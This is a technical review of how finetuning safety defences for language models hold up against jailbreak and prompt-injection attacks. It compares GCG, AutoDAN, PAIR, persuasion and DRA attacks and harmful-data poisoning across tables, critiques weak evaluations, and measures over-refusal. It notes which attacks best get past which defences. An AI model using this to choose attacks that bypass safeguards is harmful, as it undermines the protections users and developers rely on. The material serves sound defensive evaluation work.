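Another test used an attacker who slips harmful examples into the task data before SAP training. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the Llama-2 model's harmful score was 29.1% with SAP and 47.4% with SFT. This attacker doesn't adapt to SAP, and the adaptive attacker trains on benign data, so neither test covers an attacker who adapts to SAP and also uses harmful data.

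The adaptive test also leaves out prompt attacks. Its harmful scores come from plain requests, so they don't measure whether GCG or AutoDAN would succeed against the SAP model, before or after the extra training.

### Signs of false robustness

A model has false robustness if it looks safe only because the attack was too weak. Some patterns in the results give this away.

The clearest sign that an attack is too weak is a white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack. An attacker with the weights can also send prompts prepared on a surrogate, so if those prompts succeed more often than the direct search, the search has missed prompts that work. Yang and colleagues found an extreme case in a model that Meta had trained against prompt injection. They ran standard GCG for 5,000 steps with access to the weights, and the resulting universal suffix worked on none of the test inputs. A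 suffix from a related defended model, sent unchanged, worked on 63.9%. Tan and colleagues' own transfer attack also beat direct GCG, so their direct GCG rates must understate how vulnerable the finetuned models were.

It helps to record which requests each attack broke, as well as the totals, in order to calculate the share of requests broken by at least one attack. This share is a better estimate of the worst case than the rate for any single attack.

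A loss that is still falling when the budget ends is another warning. A plot of the success rate after, say, 125, 250 and 500 steps for the aligned, SFT and defended models can show how much this matters. If the SFT curve has levelled off while the defended curve is still rising, part of the gap would disappear with more steps. A longer run on a random sample of requests can show how much.

If GCG's success rate barely rises with more steps, the model may still be vulnerable, because GCG can get stuck. When Yang and colleagues gave standard GCG extra steps against a Llama-3-8B model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose only from 6% to 12%. Their stronger audit found working suffixes for 88% of the same inputs.

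More restarts from different random starting points may also restore the attack's success. Suppose one GCG run breaks 10% of requests. Five independent runs will break 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if every request has the same 10% chance in each run, but still only 10% if the same tenth of requests always breaks and the rest never do. A steep rise means that the low rate from a single run was largely bad luck in the search. Nasr and colleagues suspect this of their own search attack, whose results varied a lot between runs. They expect that GPT-5 Mini, which resisted the attack best, would also fall with a larger budget, but they didn't test this.

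All three models need the same number of restarts, since restarts can also raise the attack's success rate against an undefended model. The extra successes also need to be checked by hand.

If none of these signs appears, the result is more credible, but Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it is robust, and that testers should try hard to break it. They advise researchers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, because its designers are often best placed to see its weaknesses. They also ask researchers to release the defence in a form that others can easily prompt.

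### The case for fixed attacks

A researcher who develops finetuning defences could fairly object that adaptive attacks are a poor way to compare methods, because fixed attacks take little compute, other groups can repeat them, and every method faces the same test.

The argument based on compute is sound for a fixed list of prompts, which needs one response per prompt. It is much weaker for GCG, which evaluates 256,000 candidates per request at the usual settings. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, it typically needed a hundred queries or fewer, although each query also used a large commercial model to write the prompt.

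Repeatability is a better argument for standard attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN. Nasr and colleagues concede that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper. Competition results depend on who takes part. Researchers who design the adaptive attack on their own method have little incentive to keep improving it until it works.

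We can partly check whether fixed attacks rank defences fairly. Nasr and colleagues ran both a fixed attack and their adaptive search on seven of the defences, using scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools. The fixed attack is a single template supplied with the benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent for two commercial models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
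|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

On Gemini, the fixed and adaptive attacks put the defences in nearly the same order, with Model Armor the main exception. But the fixed attack's success rates are badly wrong, with MELON's rising from 0% under the fixed attack to 89% under the adaptive one. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack can't rank the defences because it never succeeds, even without a defence. These results come from tests of prompt-injection defences with one search run per scenario, so we can't assume that finetuning defences would keep their order equally well.

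Fixed attacks are reasonable for a first comparison if they succeed fairly often on the SFT version. The method that ranks first then most needs testing with an adaptive attack, since a method can rank first because the fixed attack is least suited to it rather than because it is safest.

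## What published jailbreak tests of finetuning defences found

SPF is the only defence discussed here with published results for both GCG and AutoDAN on finetuned models. Tests of the others use one of the two attacks, a suffix prepared on other models, or different jailbreaks. The papers also use different task data, requests and judges, so their success rates can't be ranked against each other.

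### SPF after finetuning on code

Zhang and colleagues finetuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B for five epochs on questions paired with database queries. They took harmful requests from HEx-PHI and judged the responses with the HarmBench classifier. They tested plain requests and eight jailbreaks: role-play prompts, GCG, AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo, PAIR, PAP, TAP (a method related to PAIR that explores several rewrites at once) and DRA, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it.

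The table gives some of the success rates in percent. Its last column is the share of the lost safety that the defence restored:

share restored = (SFT − defended) / (SFT − aligned)

A share of 0 means the defended model is as easy to attack as the SFT model, and a share of 1 means it is as hard to attack as the aligned model.

| Model | Attack | Aligned | SFT | SPF | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
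| Llama | none | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 1.06 |
| Llama | GCG | 21.6 | 58.8 | 5.2 | 1.44 |
| Llama | AutoDAN | 2.0 | 61.5 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| Llama | AutoDAN-Turbo | 36.6 | 100.0 | 12.9 | 1.37 |
| Mistral | none | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 2.78 |
| Mistral | GCG | 69.8 | 92.2 | 10.4 | 3.65 |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 72.5 | 95.7 | 13.2 | 3.56 |
| Mistral | AutoDAN-Turbo | 96.9 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 21.42 |
| Qwen | none | 12.1 | 27.0 | 1.5 | 1.71 |
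| Qwen | GCG | 59.2 | 85.3 | 7.5 | 2.98 |
| Qwen | AutoDAN | 47.3 | 68.1 | 5.7 | 3.00 |
| Qwen | AutoDAN-Turbo | 82.7 | 100.0 | 25.8 | 4.29 |

On these figures, SPF did more than preserve refusals. Every SPF model had a lower success rate than the aligned model it started from, so every share is above 1. Rearranging the formula shows what the excess measures:

share restored = 1 + (aligned − defended) / (SFT − aligned)

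The excess over 1 is the defended model's improvement on the aligned model, divided by the damage that SFT did. If SFT did little damage, the share can be very large. AutoDAN-Turbo already succeeded on 96.9% of requests with the aligned Mistral, so finetuning could add only 3.1 points, and dividing by 3.1 gives a share of 21. Yet the attack still succeeded on 33.6% of requests with the SPF model in that row, the highest rate for any SPF model in the table. The share is useful only next to the three rates it comes from, and an evaluator should leave it out when the SFT and aligned models differ by just a few points.

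Other attacks were stronger than GCG and AutoDAN against the SPF models. DRA scored highest on Llama, at 17.6%, and AutoDAN-Turbo scored highest on the other two. On Mistral, GCG scored 10.4%, less than a third of AutoDAN-Turbo's score, so reporting only the GCG result would understate the risk.

Two details suggest caution about the exact figures. For Qwen without an attack, the SFT rate is 27.0% in the jailbreak results but 21.8% in the main safety results, apparently for the same model. Using the lower figure would raise the share restored from 1.71 to 2.09. The 0.5% rate for AutoDAN on Llama also can't come from one response to each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests, because the lowest possible rates above zero would be 0.3% and 0.6%. The jailbreak results must therefore come from a different number of requests or an average over several runs, but Zhang and colleagues don't say which.

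### A regularity in the SFT rates

Finetuning multiplied the success rates of several attacks on the same model by almost the same factor, which is harder to explain. On Qwen, multiplying the aligned rate by 1.44 gives the SFT rate to within 0.1 percentage points for role-play prompts, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, PAP and TAP. On Mistral, a factor of 1.32 gives all six SFT rates to within 0.2 points. On Llama, the rates for GCG, PAIR, PAP and TAP rose by a factor of about 2.7, while those for AutoDAN and role-play prompts rose far more.

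These attacks work in different ways, and with a few hundred requests chance alone should move each rate by several points, so separately measured rates would be very unlikely to line up this closely. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a rescaling step that Zhang and colleagues don't describe. Until someone explains the pattern or repeats the tests, the SFT column is weak evidence of how much finetuning helped each attack. The share restored has the same weakness because it depends on the SFT rate. The comparison between the aligned and SPF models is safer to interpret because it doesn't use the SFT column.

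### Why a defended model can score below the aligned one

SPF has no step that trains the model to refuse. It only removes parts of the task gradient, so the resulting model should be about as safe as the aligned one, or slightly less safe. It could end up much less safe in at least three ways.

Zhang and colleagues think that SPF adds robustness. Some training steps happen to make refusals more likely, and SPF changes only the steps that conflict with refusals. The model therefore keeps the accidental gains in safety, which add up over many steps, and avoids most of the losses.

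Zhang and colleagues' results on harmful data partly support this. The gradients of harmful examples mostly oppose the safety gradient, so training on them should produce few accidental safety gains. The SPF models trained on 100 harmful pairs for five epochs barely changed. On plain requests, Llama went from 1.5% to 1.9%, Mistral from 23.6% to 24.0% and Qwen from 12.1% to 12.4%. However, Zhang and colleagues also report that with more epochs the rate approaches zero on every dataset, including the harmful one, and it is hard to see where those gains would come from.

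Another possibility is that the SPF models refuse more requests of every kind. Mistral went from answering 23.6% of plain harmful requests to 4.2%, after training on only database queries and one repeated refusal example that SPF uses to find the safety direction. It could easily also be refusing more harmless requests that sound suspicious. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed, so the models don't refuse nearly everything, but exam questions seldom resemble harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models refuse harmless requests.

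Garbled answers are a less likely explanation. On plain requests, GPT-4 gave the SPF version of Llama an average harmfulness rating of 1.00, so practically every response got the lowest grade. Under the grading instructions, that grade means the response declined the request or steered towards something acceptable. A judge might still give it to nonsense, and reading a sample of the responses would check this.

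The attacks may also have been too weak against the SPF models in particular. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of steps, suffix length or number of restarts for GCG. They also don't state, in the main text or the appendix, whether they searched for new prompts on each model. If they reused prompts optimised on the SFT model, the SPF model was tested only against a transfer attack.

A weak search can't fully explain the result, though, because the SPF models also did better than the aligned ones on plain requests, which involve no search. SPF also reduced GCG's success rate on Llama by a factor of eleven, from 58.8% to 5.2%. When Tan and colleagues sent GCG prompts from parent models to finetuned versions without any defence, a little under half of the working prompts still worked. Imperfect transfer could therefore explain part of SPF's reduction, but probably not most of it unless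 SPF moves the model unusually far from the SFT version.

SPF most likely adds refusals on benign task data, and the jailbreak figures probably overstate the gain by an unknown amount. It is still unclear whether the added refusals are selective. Testing with a few hundred harmless but suspicious-sounding requests would do much to answer that.

### GCG tests of SaLoRA and deeper alignment

Li and colleagues used GCG in a transfer test of SaLoRA, the defence that keeps the LoRA correction away from safety directions. They ran the universal version of GCG on Vicuna and Llama-2 for 1,000 steps and obtained a 128-token suffix. They added it to AdvBench requests and sent these to finetuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The attack never used the tested models' weights, and the surrogate models were unrelated or distantly related to them.

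The suffix is more than six times as long as GCG's usual 20 tokens, and the search ran for twice the usual number of steps. The extra length and steps don't help much if the surrogate models are poor. In Tan and colleagues' tests, suffixes optimised on a similar pair of models almost never worked on finetuned versions of Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model that Li and colleagues attacked.

Li and colleagues report that SaLoRA was about as safe as the original model under this attack. It was clearly safer than ordinary LoRA. It was also safer than the defences InferAligner, which adjusts hidden states while the model answers, and Safe LoRA, which edits the LoRA correction after training. They give the results only as a chart.

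SaLoRA had a lower harmful score than ordinary LoRA even without an attack, so a lower score under GCG doesn't show that SaLoRA resists GCG. After finetuning on Alpaca with rank 16 (the rank sets the size of the LoRA matrices), Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful score of 11.7% on plain AdvBench requests with ordinary LoRA and 2.9% with SaLoRA, compared with 1.4% for the aligned model. To see what the attack added, we would need each model's harmful score on the same requests with and without the GCG suffix.

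SaLoRA computes its safety directions from 70% of AdvBench. Li and colleagues used the remaining 30% to test plain requests, but they don't say whether the suffix test was also limited to those, so it may have included requests used to compute the directions.

Qi, Panda and colleagues report that deeper-alignment training lowered GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat to just under 20% on both AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The model had not yet been finetuned on a downstream task, so the results don't show how much of this resistance would survive finetuning on code or maths.

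The same training reduced GCG's successes by 71% on AdvBench and by half on HEx-PHI, even though the final rates are almost equal. Reporting the relative reduction on only one set could therefore make the method look considerably better or worse than it does on the other.

### When several defences face the same attack

The jailbreak tests of SPF included no rival defences, so they don't show which defence best resists attack. Zhang and colleagues compared SPF with nine published defences only on plain requests. After Llama was finetuned on a mixture of maths and harmful examples, the success rate was 97.4% for SFT, 27.4% for Vaccine, 15.3% for Antidote, 12.6% for Lisa, 1.5% for deeper alignment and 0.0% for SPF.

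With 330 requests, the gap between deeper alignment and SPF is about five responses. The gap is larger for models finetuned on code, the same data used in the jailbreak tests. On Llama, the scores are 10.8% for deeper alignment and 0.0% for SPF, and on Mistral they are 20.2% and 4.2%. Still, deeper alignment was designed to keep a model safe even after its response begins harmfully. GCG and AutoDAN are meant to force that kind of opening, so deeper alignment might do relatively better under those attacks than on plain requests.

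It is also unclear which version of deeper alignment this was. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed two separate methods, one that trains on refusals starting partway into an answer and one that uses a penalty to protect the first few tokens during finetuning. Zhang and colleagues' formula for deeper alignment describes the first method, but their summary of earlier work describes the second.

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested their defence, WSR-Tune, and eight others against jailbreaks on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, all finetuned on maths. WSR-Tune rewrites the weights in coordinates fitted to safety examples, freezes the 10% that matter most for refusals and trains the rest. They used HarmBench's tools to create AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP prompts from AdvBench requests, but did not test GCG. They counted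 an attack as successful unless the response began with a refusal phrase.

The table gives success rates in percent for four of the defences on Llama-2-7b-chat. SN-Tune freezes neurons that seem important for safety, SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the task data, and SEAL selects task examples that are compatible with safety data.

| Defence | Plain requests | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP | Average |
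|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN-Tune | 0.0 | 17.7 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 27.2 |
| SafeInstr | 0.0 | 0.4 | 18.9 | 35.0 | 13.6 |
| SEAL | 0.0 | 4.2 | 16.9 | 29.9 | 12.8 |
| WSR-Tune | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 18.0 | 6.9 |

All four defences look perfect on plain requests, but two of the jailbreaks succeed against SN-Tune almost half the time. An evaluator who tested only plain requests would have missed this. Testing with AutoDAN alone would also be misleading. Under AutoDAN, SafeInstr looks nearly as good as WSR-Tune and safer than SEAL, but SEAL does better than SafeInstr under PAIR and PAP.

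The refusal-phrase judge probably inflates the harmful scores in the PAP column, because a model may respond to a persuasion attempt with a harmless answer that contains no refusal. Kim and colleagues say WSR-Tune keeps its advantage in balancing safety and accuracy when WildGuard, a language model trained as a judge, labels the responses instead.

The headline figure is the average of four columns, one of which is for plain requests. For models that refuse every plain request, including that column lowers the average by a quarter and hides some of the differences between attacks. Without it, WSR-Tune's 6.9% becomes 9.2%. The main comparison uses SFT as its reference point and has no row for the aligned model, so we can't use it to calculate what share of the lost safety was restored.

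### How much of a difference is noise

A side experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how noisy these averages are. They reran WSR-Tune after reordering its output coordinates and flipping some of their signs. In exact arithmetic, this should make no difference, because WSR-Tune decides separately for each coefficient whether to freeze it, and the optimiser also updates each one separately. The average success rate nevertheless rose from 6.9% to 8.4%. Tiny rounding differences can grow during training, and the attacks involve some randomness, so two runs of what is mathematically the same method can differ by 1.5 percentage points.

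Several of the published gaps are small. WSR-Tune had the lowest average harmful score on only one of the six models, Llama-3.2-3B, where it scored 6.40% and a method called SafeDelta scored 6.48%. On Llama-3.1-8B, four of the eight rivals had a lower average than WSR-Tune. Kim and colleagues claim that WSR-Tune offers the best balance between safety and task accuracy, not that it is the hardest to jailbreak.

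Evidence that the change of coordinates itself helps is mixed. On Llama-2-7b-chat, freezing the most important 10% of weights in their ordinary form gave an average of 9.2%, compared with 6.9% for WSR-Tune. That gap isn't much larger than the difference between the two equivalent runs. On a Llama-2-7B that Kim and colleagues safety-trained themselves, the gap was much wider, with 34.0% for ordinary freezing and 14.7% for WSR-Tune.

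SN-Tune did worse than SFT on all six models. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average harmful score was 54.4%, compared with 9.3% for SFT. These differences are too large to be noise, and they are strange, because protecting safety neurons should not make a model six times easier to jailbreak than no protection does. Perhaps the unfrozen weights change more to compensate, or perhaps the method's settings suit other models better. Researchers also seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, so another group should confirm a result this extreme before it counts against SN-Tune.

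The two groups agree on at least one comparison. Zhang and colleagues found Lisa safer than SafeInstr, which they call SafeTune, on Llama-3.1-8B (12.6% against 29.4% on plain requests). Kim and colleagues found the same order on that model with their mixture of plain requests and jailbreaks, with averages of 3.5% and 6.2%. This is only one pair of methods, but the order held despite different task data, requests and judges.

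Attack success rates differ greatly between the two studies. Kim and colleagues report an average of 9.3% over four attacks for SFT on Llama-3.1-8B, so no single attack can have exceeded about 37%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of SFT on the same model, AutoDAN succeeded on 61.5% of requests and PAP on 77.8%. Some of the difference may come from the finetuning task, since database code weakened refusals more than maths did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. AdvBench requests are also easier to refuse than those in HEx-PHI.

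### Jailbreaks without an optimised prompt

EnchTable is a defence for models that have already been finetuned. It computes a "safety vector", the difference in weights between a safe model and one deliberately made unsafe, and adds a scaled version to the finetuned model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, tested three public models built on Llama-3-8B, one each for code, maths and medicine, against ten jailbreaks, which did not include GCG or AutoDAN.

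Three of the ten jailbreaks change the style of the request (slang, misspellings and role play), and five use persuasion, such as citing evidence or an expert. The other two are ICA, which puts example exchanges in the prompt, and DRA. Most need only one message and no search.

With the style changes, the rate of unsafe responses was often above 40% for the finetuned models, and 30% to 60% for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama-3. With EnchTable, the rate stayed below 10%. Persuasion was harder to stop. For misrepresentation, in which the attacker poses as someone with a legitimate reason to ask, EnchTable reduced the rate on code and maths models from above 80% to between 25% and 45%.

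We can't tell from EnchTable's results how much safety the finetuning removed. Wu and colleagues use the instruction-tuned Llama-3 as a benchmark for acceptable safety, but they downloaded the finetuned models, and their method also covers models finetuned from a base model that had no safety training. If the starting model never learned to refuse, the defence is adding refusals rather than preserving them. As with SPF, models that score below the benchmark may also be refusing harmless requests.

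Reported success rates for DRA differ widely between papers. Wu and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned Llama-3 already withstood it well, and that EnchTable brought its success rate close to zero. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DRA succeeded on 73.5% of requests with the aligned Llama-3.1-8B and on every request with the SFT version, and it was the most successful attack on SPF. The papers used different Llama versions and judges, but a gap this wide probably also reflects different attack implementations or budgets. A claim that a defence resists DRA, GCG or AutoDAN means little without those details.

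### The tests side by side

| Defence | Finetuned on | Models | Attacks | Other defences under the same attacks | Result with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | database code | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | GCG, AutoDAN and six others; budget and source of the prompts not stated | none | GCG 5–10%, AutoDAN 1–13%, strongest attack 18–34% |
| SaLoRA | not stated for this test, probably Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B | one GCG suffix transferred from Vicuna and Llama-2 | InferAligner, Safe LoRA | similar to the aligned model; chart only |
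| Deeper alignment | no task afterwards | Llama-2-7b-chat | GCG | none | 18–19% |
| WSR-Tune | maths | six models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | AutoDAN, PAIR, PAP | eight | on Llama-2-7b-chat: AutoDAN 0%, PAIR 10%, PAP 18% |
| EnchTable | code, maths, medicine | three models based on Llama-3-8B | ten jailbreaks without GCG or AutoDAN | none | below 10% for style changes, 25–45% for misrepresentation on code and maths |

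SAP is not in the table because its harmful scores come from plain requests rather than jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues also used only plain requests to test the nine rival methods in their comparison. SN-Tune's results show how much vulnerability to jailbreaks such a test can miss.

In every test, jailbreaks were less successful against the defended model than against the undefended one, and the drops for SPF and EnchTable are too large to be noise. The researchers who proposed each defence also ran its tests, using models with at most 13 billion parameters. Persuasion was the most successful attack on WSR-Tune in the detailed results for Llama-2-7b-chat, and it remained a clear weakness of EnchTable. A defence that resists GCG and AutoDAN therefore still needs to be tested with PAP or a similar persuasion attack.

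These results don't show which defence resists GCG best. Only SaLoRA's test used GCG on more than one defence, and it reused an existing suffix. None of the five tests combines a GCG search on each finetuned model, a stated attack budget and a second defence under the same conditions. Until someone runs such a test, developers choosing between SPF and deeper alignment can compare them after finetuning only on plain requests.

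## Weighing lower harmfulness against task accuracy

Developers finetune a model to make it better at a task, so a defence is only useful if the model still learns that task. The harmful score doesn't measure this. A model that refuses every request scores 0%, and a model that barely changes during finetuning keeps the score it started with. In the tests of SPF by Zhang and colleagues, the aligned Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.5% of plain harmful requests before finetuning, so skipping the finetuning would have tied for second place in their comparison of ten defences. But the model's accuracy on maths problems would have stayed at 76.7%, compared with 84.9% after SFT.

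### Measuring what the model learned

Finetune accuracy (FA) is the percentage of held-out task examples that the model answers correctly:

FA = (100 / M) · Σⱼ C(uⱼ, yⱼ)

M is the number of test examples, and C is 1 if the response yⱼ to the question uⱼ is correct and 0 otherwise. For sentiment or news classification, the evaluator checks whether the response matches the label. For the maths problems in GSM8K, it checks only the final number, so a right answer from faulty reasoning counts as correct.

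Summaries and chat responses have no single correct answer, so researchers measure how close a response is to a reference answer. ROUGE-1 counts the words the two share. Zhang and colleagues also use it for database queries, where it works poorly. Common implementations ignore punctuation, including "<" and ">", so a query for staff under 40 can get a perfect score when the correct query is for staff over 40. Running both queries and comparing the results would be a better test.

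BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Wu and colleagues use it to test SAP on chat data. Llama-2 scored 0.447 before finetuning on Alpaca and 0.514 after SFT. The gain is only 0.067, so a defence that lowers the score by 0.02 loses almost a third of it. Some of the gain may also come from style, since a model gets closer to Alpaca's answers by copying their length and tone.

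Another substitute is the win rate, the percentage of responses that a judge prefers to a reference response. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 judge 105 responses per model this way. With so few responses, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Their defence had a win rate of 58.1% and SFT 61.4%, a difference of three or four responses.

Whatever the measure, it helps to calculate how much of the improvement from finetuning the defended model kept:

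share of task gain kept = (defended − aligned) / (SFT − aligned)

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the aligned model had an accuracy of 76.7%. SFT raised this to 84.9% and Vaccine to 80.5%, so Vaccine achieved less than half of SFT's gain.

### General ability and over-refusal

A defence can also damage abilities that the task doesn't use. Researchers often check for this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. With BackdoorAlign, which trains the model to refuse when the vendor adds a secret trigger to the prompt, Llama's maths accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.0%, but its MMLU score fell from 68.5% to 60.2%. SFT raised MMLU slightly, to 69.2%, so finetuning alone doesn't explain the loss.

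Maths problems and exam questions don't reveal over-refusal, because they seldom sound dangerous. XSTest, a common test for it, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 harmful prompts, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench, a newer set, has about 80,000 prompts that language models helped to write, including roughly a thousand hard ones. A larger set gives more precise refusal rates, but someone still has to check that its prompts are harmless.

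The over-refusal rate is the percentage of harmless requests that a model refuses. As with the harmful score, the evaluator needs to measure it for the aligned, SFT and defended models. If the aligned model refuses 8% of harmless requests, the SFT model 3% and the defended model 20%, the defence has made the model refuse more harmless requests than it did before finetuning. The main comparisons of SPF, SAP and Antibody all omit this test.

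### How training settings move both numbers

Training longer or on more data usually improves the task score and weakens refusals. Nguyen and colleagues show this for Booster on Llama-2-7B by finetuning on GSM8K datasets of different sizes, with a fifth of the examples replaced by harmful ones. They also tried Booster with an extra refusal term, which trains the model during alignment to keep refusing after a simulated step in a harmful direction. All results are percentages.

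| Training examples | Booster, HS | Booster, FA | With refusal term, HS | With refusal term, FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 15.3 |
| 1,500 | 31.8 | 18.3 | 28.9 | 16.5 |
| 2,000 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 18.9 |
| 2,500 | 44.5 | 19.9 | 48.5 | 20.2 |

Booster would look like an excellent defence if tested only with 500 examples, and like a failure if tested only with 2,500. Nguyen and colleagues repeated in their ICLR 2026 slides that larger samples raise both accuracy and harmfulness. The amount of training isn't necessarily the cause, because the largest dataset also contains 500 harmful examples instead of 100.

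More epochs have a similar effect even when the data is harmless. Zhang and colleagues finetuned Llama on database code for up to 20 epochs. With Lisa, the attack success rate on plain requests rose from 14.8% after five epochs to 32.4% after 20. With SFT, it was only 28.5% after five. Unless the extra epochs improved the queries a good deal, a short SFT run would have been a better choice than a long run with Lisa. SFT with less training therefore belongs in any comparison, since it is easy to try.

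The learning rate matters too, but its effect is less regular. Wu and colleagues varied it for SAP while keeping the strength of SAP's disturbance fixed. Doubling the rate from 0.00005 to 0.0001 raised BLEURT from 0.501 to 0.521 and left the harmful score at about 23%. Doubling it again raised the harmful score to 25.5% and lowered BLEURT to 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of epochs. Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10% for up to 100 epochs but rose sharply at a learning rate of 0.0001. Their chart shows only harmful scores, so we can't tell how much the models learned at the settings where they stayed safe.

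Every defence also has a setting that controls its strength. In SPF it is k, the number of safety directions removed from the task gradient. Removing ten was enough to stop nearly all harmful answers, while removing 100 or 1,000 noticeably reduced maths accuracy. A stronger safety term doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. When Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal term to Antibody with a weight of 0.05, the harmful score fell from 4.4% to 1.2% and accuracy rose from 13.8% to 15.1%. Raising the weight to 0.5 made both results worse.

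### Comparing methods at equal accuracy

Because the settings matter so much, comparing two defences with the same settings can be unfair. One may look safer because it learned less of the task. To avoid this, researchers can train each method at several settings, plot the harmful score against accuracy, and compare the curves at the same accuracy.

The Booster results allow a rough comparison at equal accuracy. With 1,000 examples, adding the refusal term seems to reduce the harmful score by 3.7 points, from 9.1% to 5.3%, but accuracy also falls from 16.3% to 15.3%. A straight line between Booster's results without the term for 500 and 1,000 examples gives a harmful score of about 6.7% at 15.3% accuracy, so the improvement at equal accuracy is only about 1.4 points.

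Antibody itself does better in this comparison. Before finetuning, it trains the model so that a small step towards harmful answers hardly makes them more likely. During finetuning, it weights each example by how much more probable the example's answer is than a generic refusal under the model. Harmful examples get low weights, so they have little effect. With 1,000 examples, Antibody had a harmful score of 1.2% and an accuracy of 15.1%. On the line, Booster's harmful score at that accuracy is about 6.1%, which reduces Antibody's lead from 7.8 points to 4.8.

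Both estimates probably make the newer method look better than it is, because Booster's harmful score rises faster as the dataset grows and its true curve is likely to lie below the line. A proper comparison would also vary the learning rate or the number of epochs instead of the dataset, since a finetuning service can't choose the data its customers upload.

If a paper gives only one result per method, we can still check whether one method dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A developer who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose the dominated method. But dominance at one setting may not hold at another. When Wu and colleagues finetuned Llama-2 with rank-8 LoRA, SAP dominated SafeInstr. At rank 32, SAP was still safer (23.1% against 26.8%), but SafeInstr had the higher BLEURT score (0.535 against 0.528), so neither dominated.

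### Ten defences on maths and harmful data

In one of the broadest comparisons, Zhang and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on GSM8K mixed with harmful examples. In addition to the defences already described, they tested RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise before finetuning, and DirectionAlign, which resets harmful weight changes afterwards. The table is ordered by attack success rate on plain requests. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the accuracy figures.

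| Method | Attack success rate | Maths accuracy | MMLU | Share of maths gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | 0.0 | 84.7 | 69.0 | 98 |
| Deeper alignment (DeepAlign) | 1.5 | 83.6 | 68.8 | 84 |
| EnchTable | 5.4 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 89 |
| DirectionAlign | 7.5 | 83.4 | 67.2 | 82 |
| Lisa | 12.6 | 83.2 | 66.3 | 79 |
| Antidote | 15.3 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 52 |
| BackdoorAlign | 19.5 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 52 |
| Vaccine | 27.4 | 80.5 | 63.0 | 46 |
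| SafeInstr (SafeTune) | 29.4 | 82.7 | 65.1 | 73 |
| RepNoise | 35.2 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 33 |
| SFT | 97.4 | 84.9 | 69.2 | 100 |

SPF dominates the other nine defences, meaning that it is at least as good as each of them on both attack success rate and accuracy, and better on at least one. It doesn't dominate SFT, because SFT solved about three more of the 1,319 test problems. Among the other nine defences, only deeper alignment and EnchTable are not dominated by another of the nine. Deeper alignment has the lower attack success rate of the two, and EnchTable has the higher accuracy. Lisa, for example, does worse than either of them on both measures.

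SPF is clearly safer than EnchTable on these requests, but their accuracy is practically the same. SPF solves only nine more problems, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. The 55-problem gap between SPF and Vaccine is much harder to attribute to chance.

The ranking also depends on how harm is scored. Deeper alignment has a lower attack success rate than EnchTable, but GPT-4 rates its responses slightly more harmful on average (1.28 against 1.22). By that rating, EnchTable dominates deeper alignment.

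For both SFT and SPF, the maths accuracy, the MMLU score and the score on a harder version of MMLU are the same to three decimal places as in an experiment without harmful data. Separate training runs seldom agree so exactly, so Zhang and colleagues may have reused the earlier figures. A hundred harmful examples among more than 7,000 maths problems probably wouldn't change accuracy much, but the table isn't evidence of that if nobody measured accuracy again.

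### Do other tests give the same ranking?

Wu and colleagues tested three of the same defences on Alpaca, so we can check whether the ranking holds. They averaged their results over Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5, and the training data contained no harmful examples.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues: attack success rate | Zhang and colleagues: maths accuracy | Wu and colleagues: harmful score | Wu and colleagues: BLEURT |
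|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 97.4% | 84.9% | 37.4% | 0.516 |
| Vaccine | 27.4% | 80.5% | 29.2% | 0.489 |
| SafeInstr | 29.4% | 82.7% | 26.2% | 0.511 |
| Lisa | 12.6% | 83.2% | 25.9% | 0.501 |
| The paper's own method | 0.0% (SPF) | 84.7% | 23.1% (SAP) | 0.519 |

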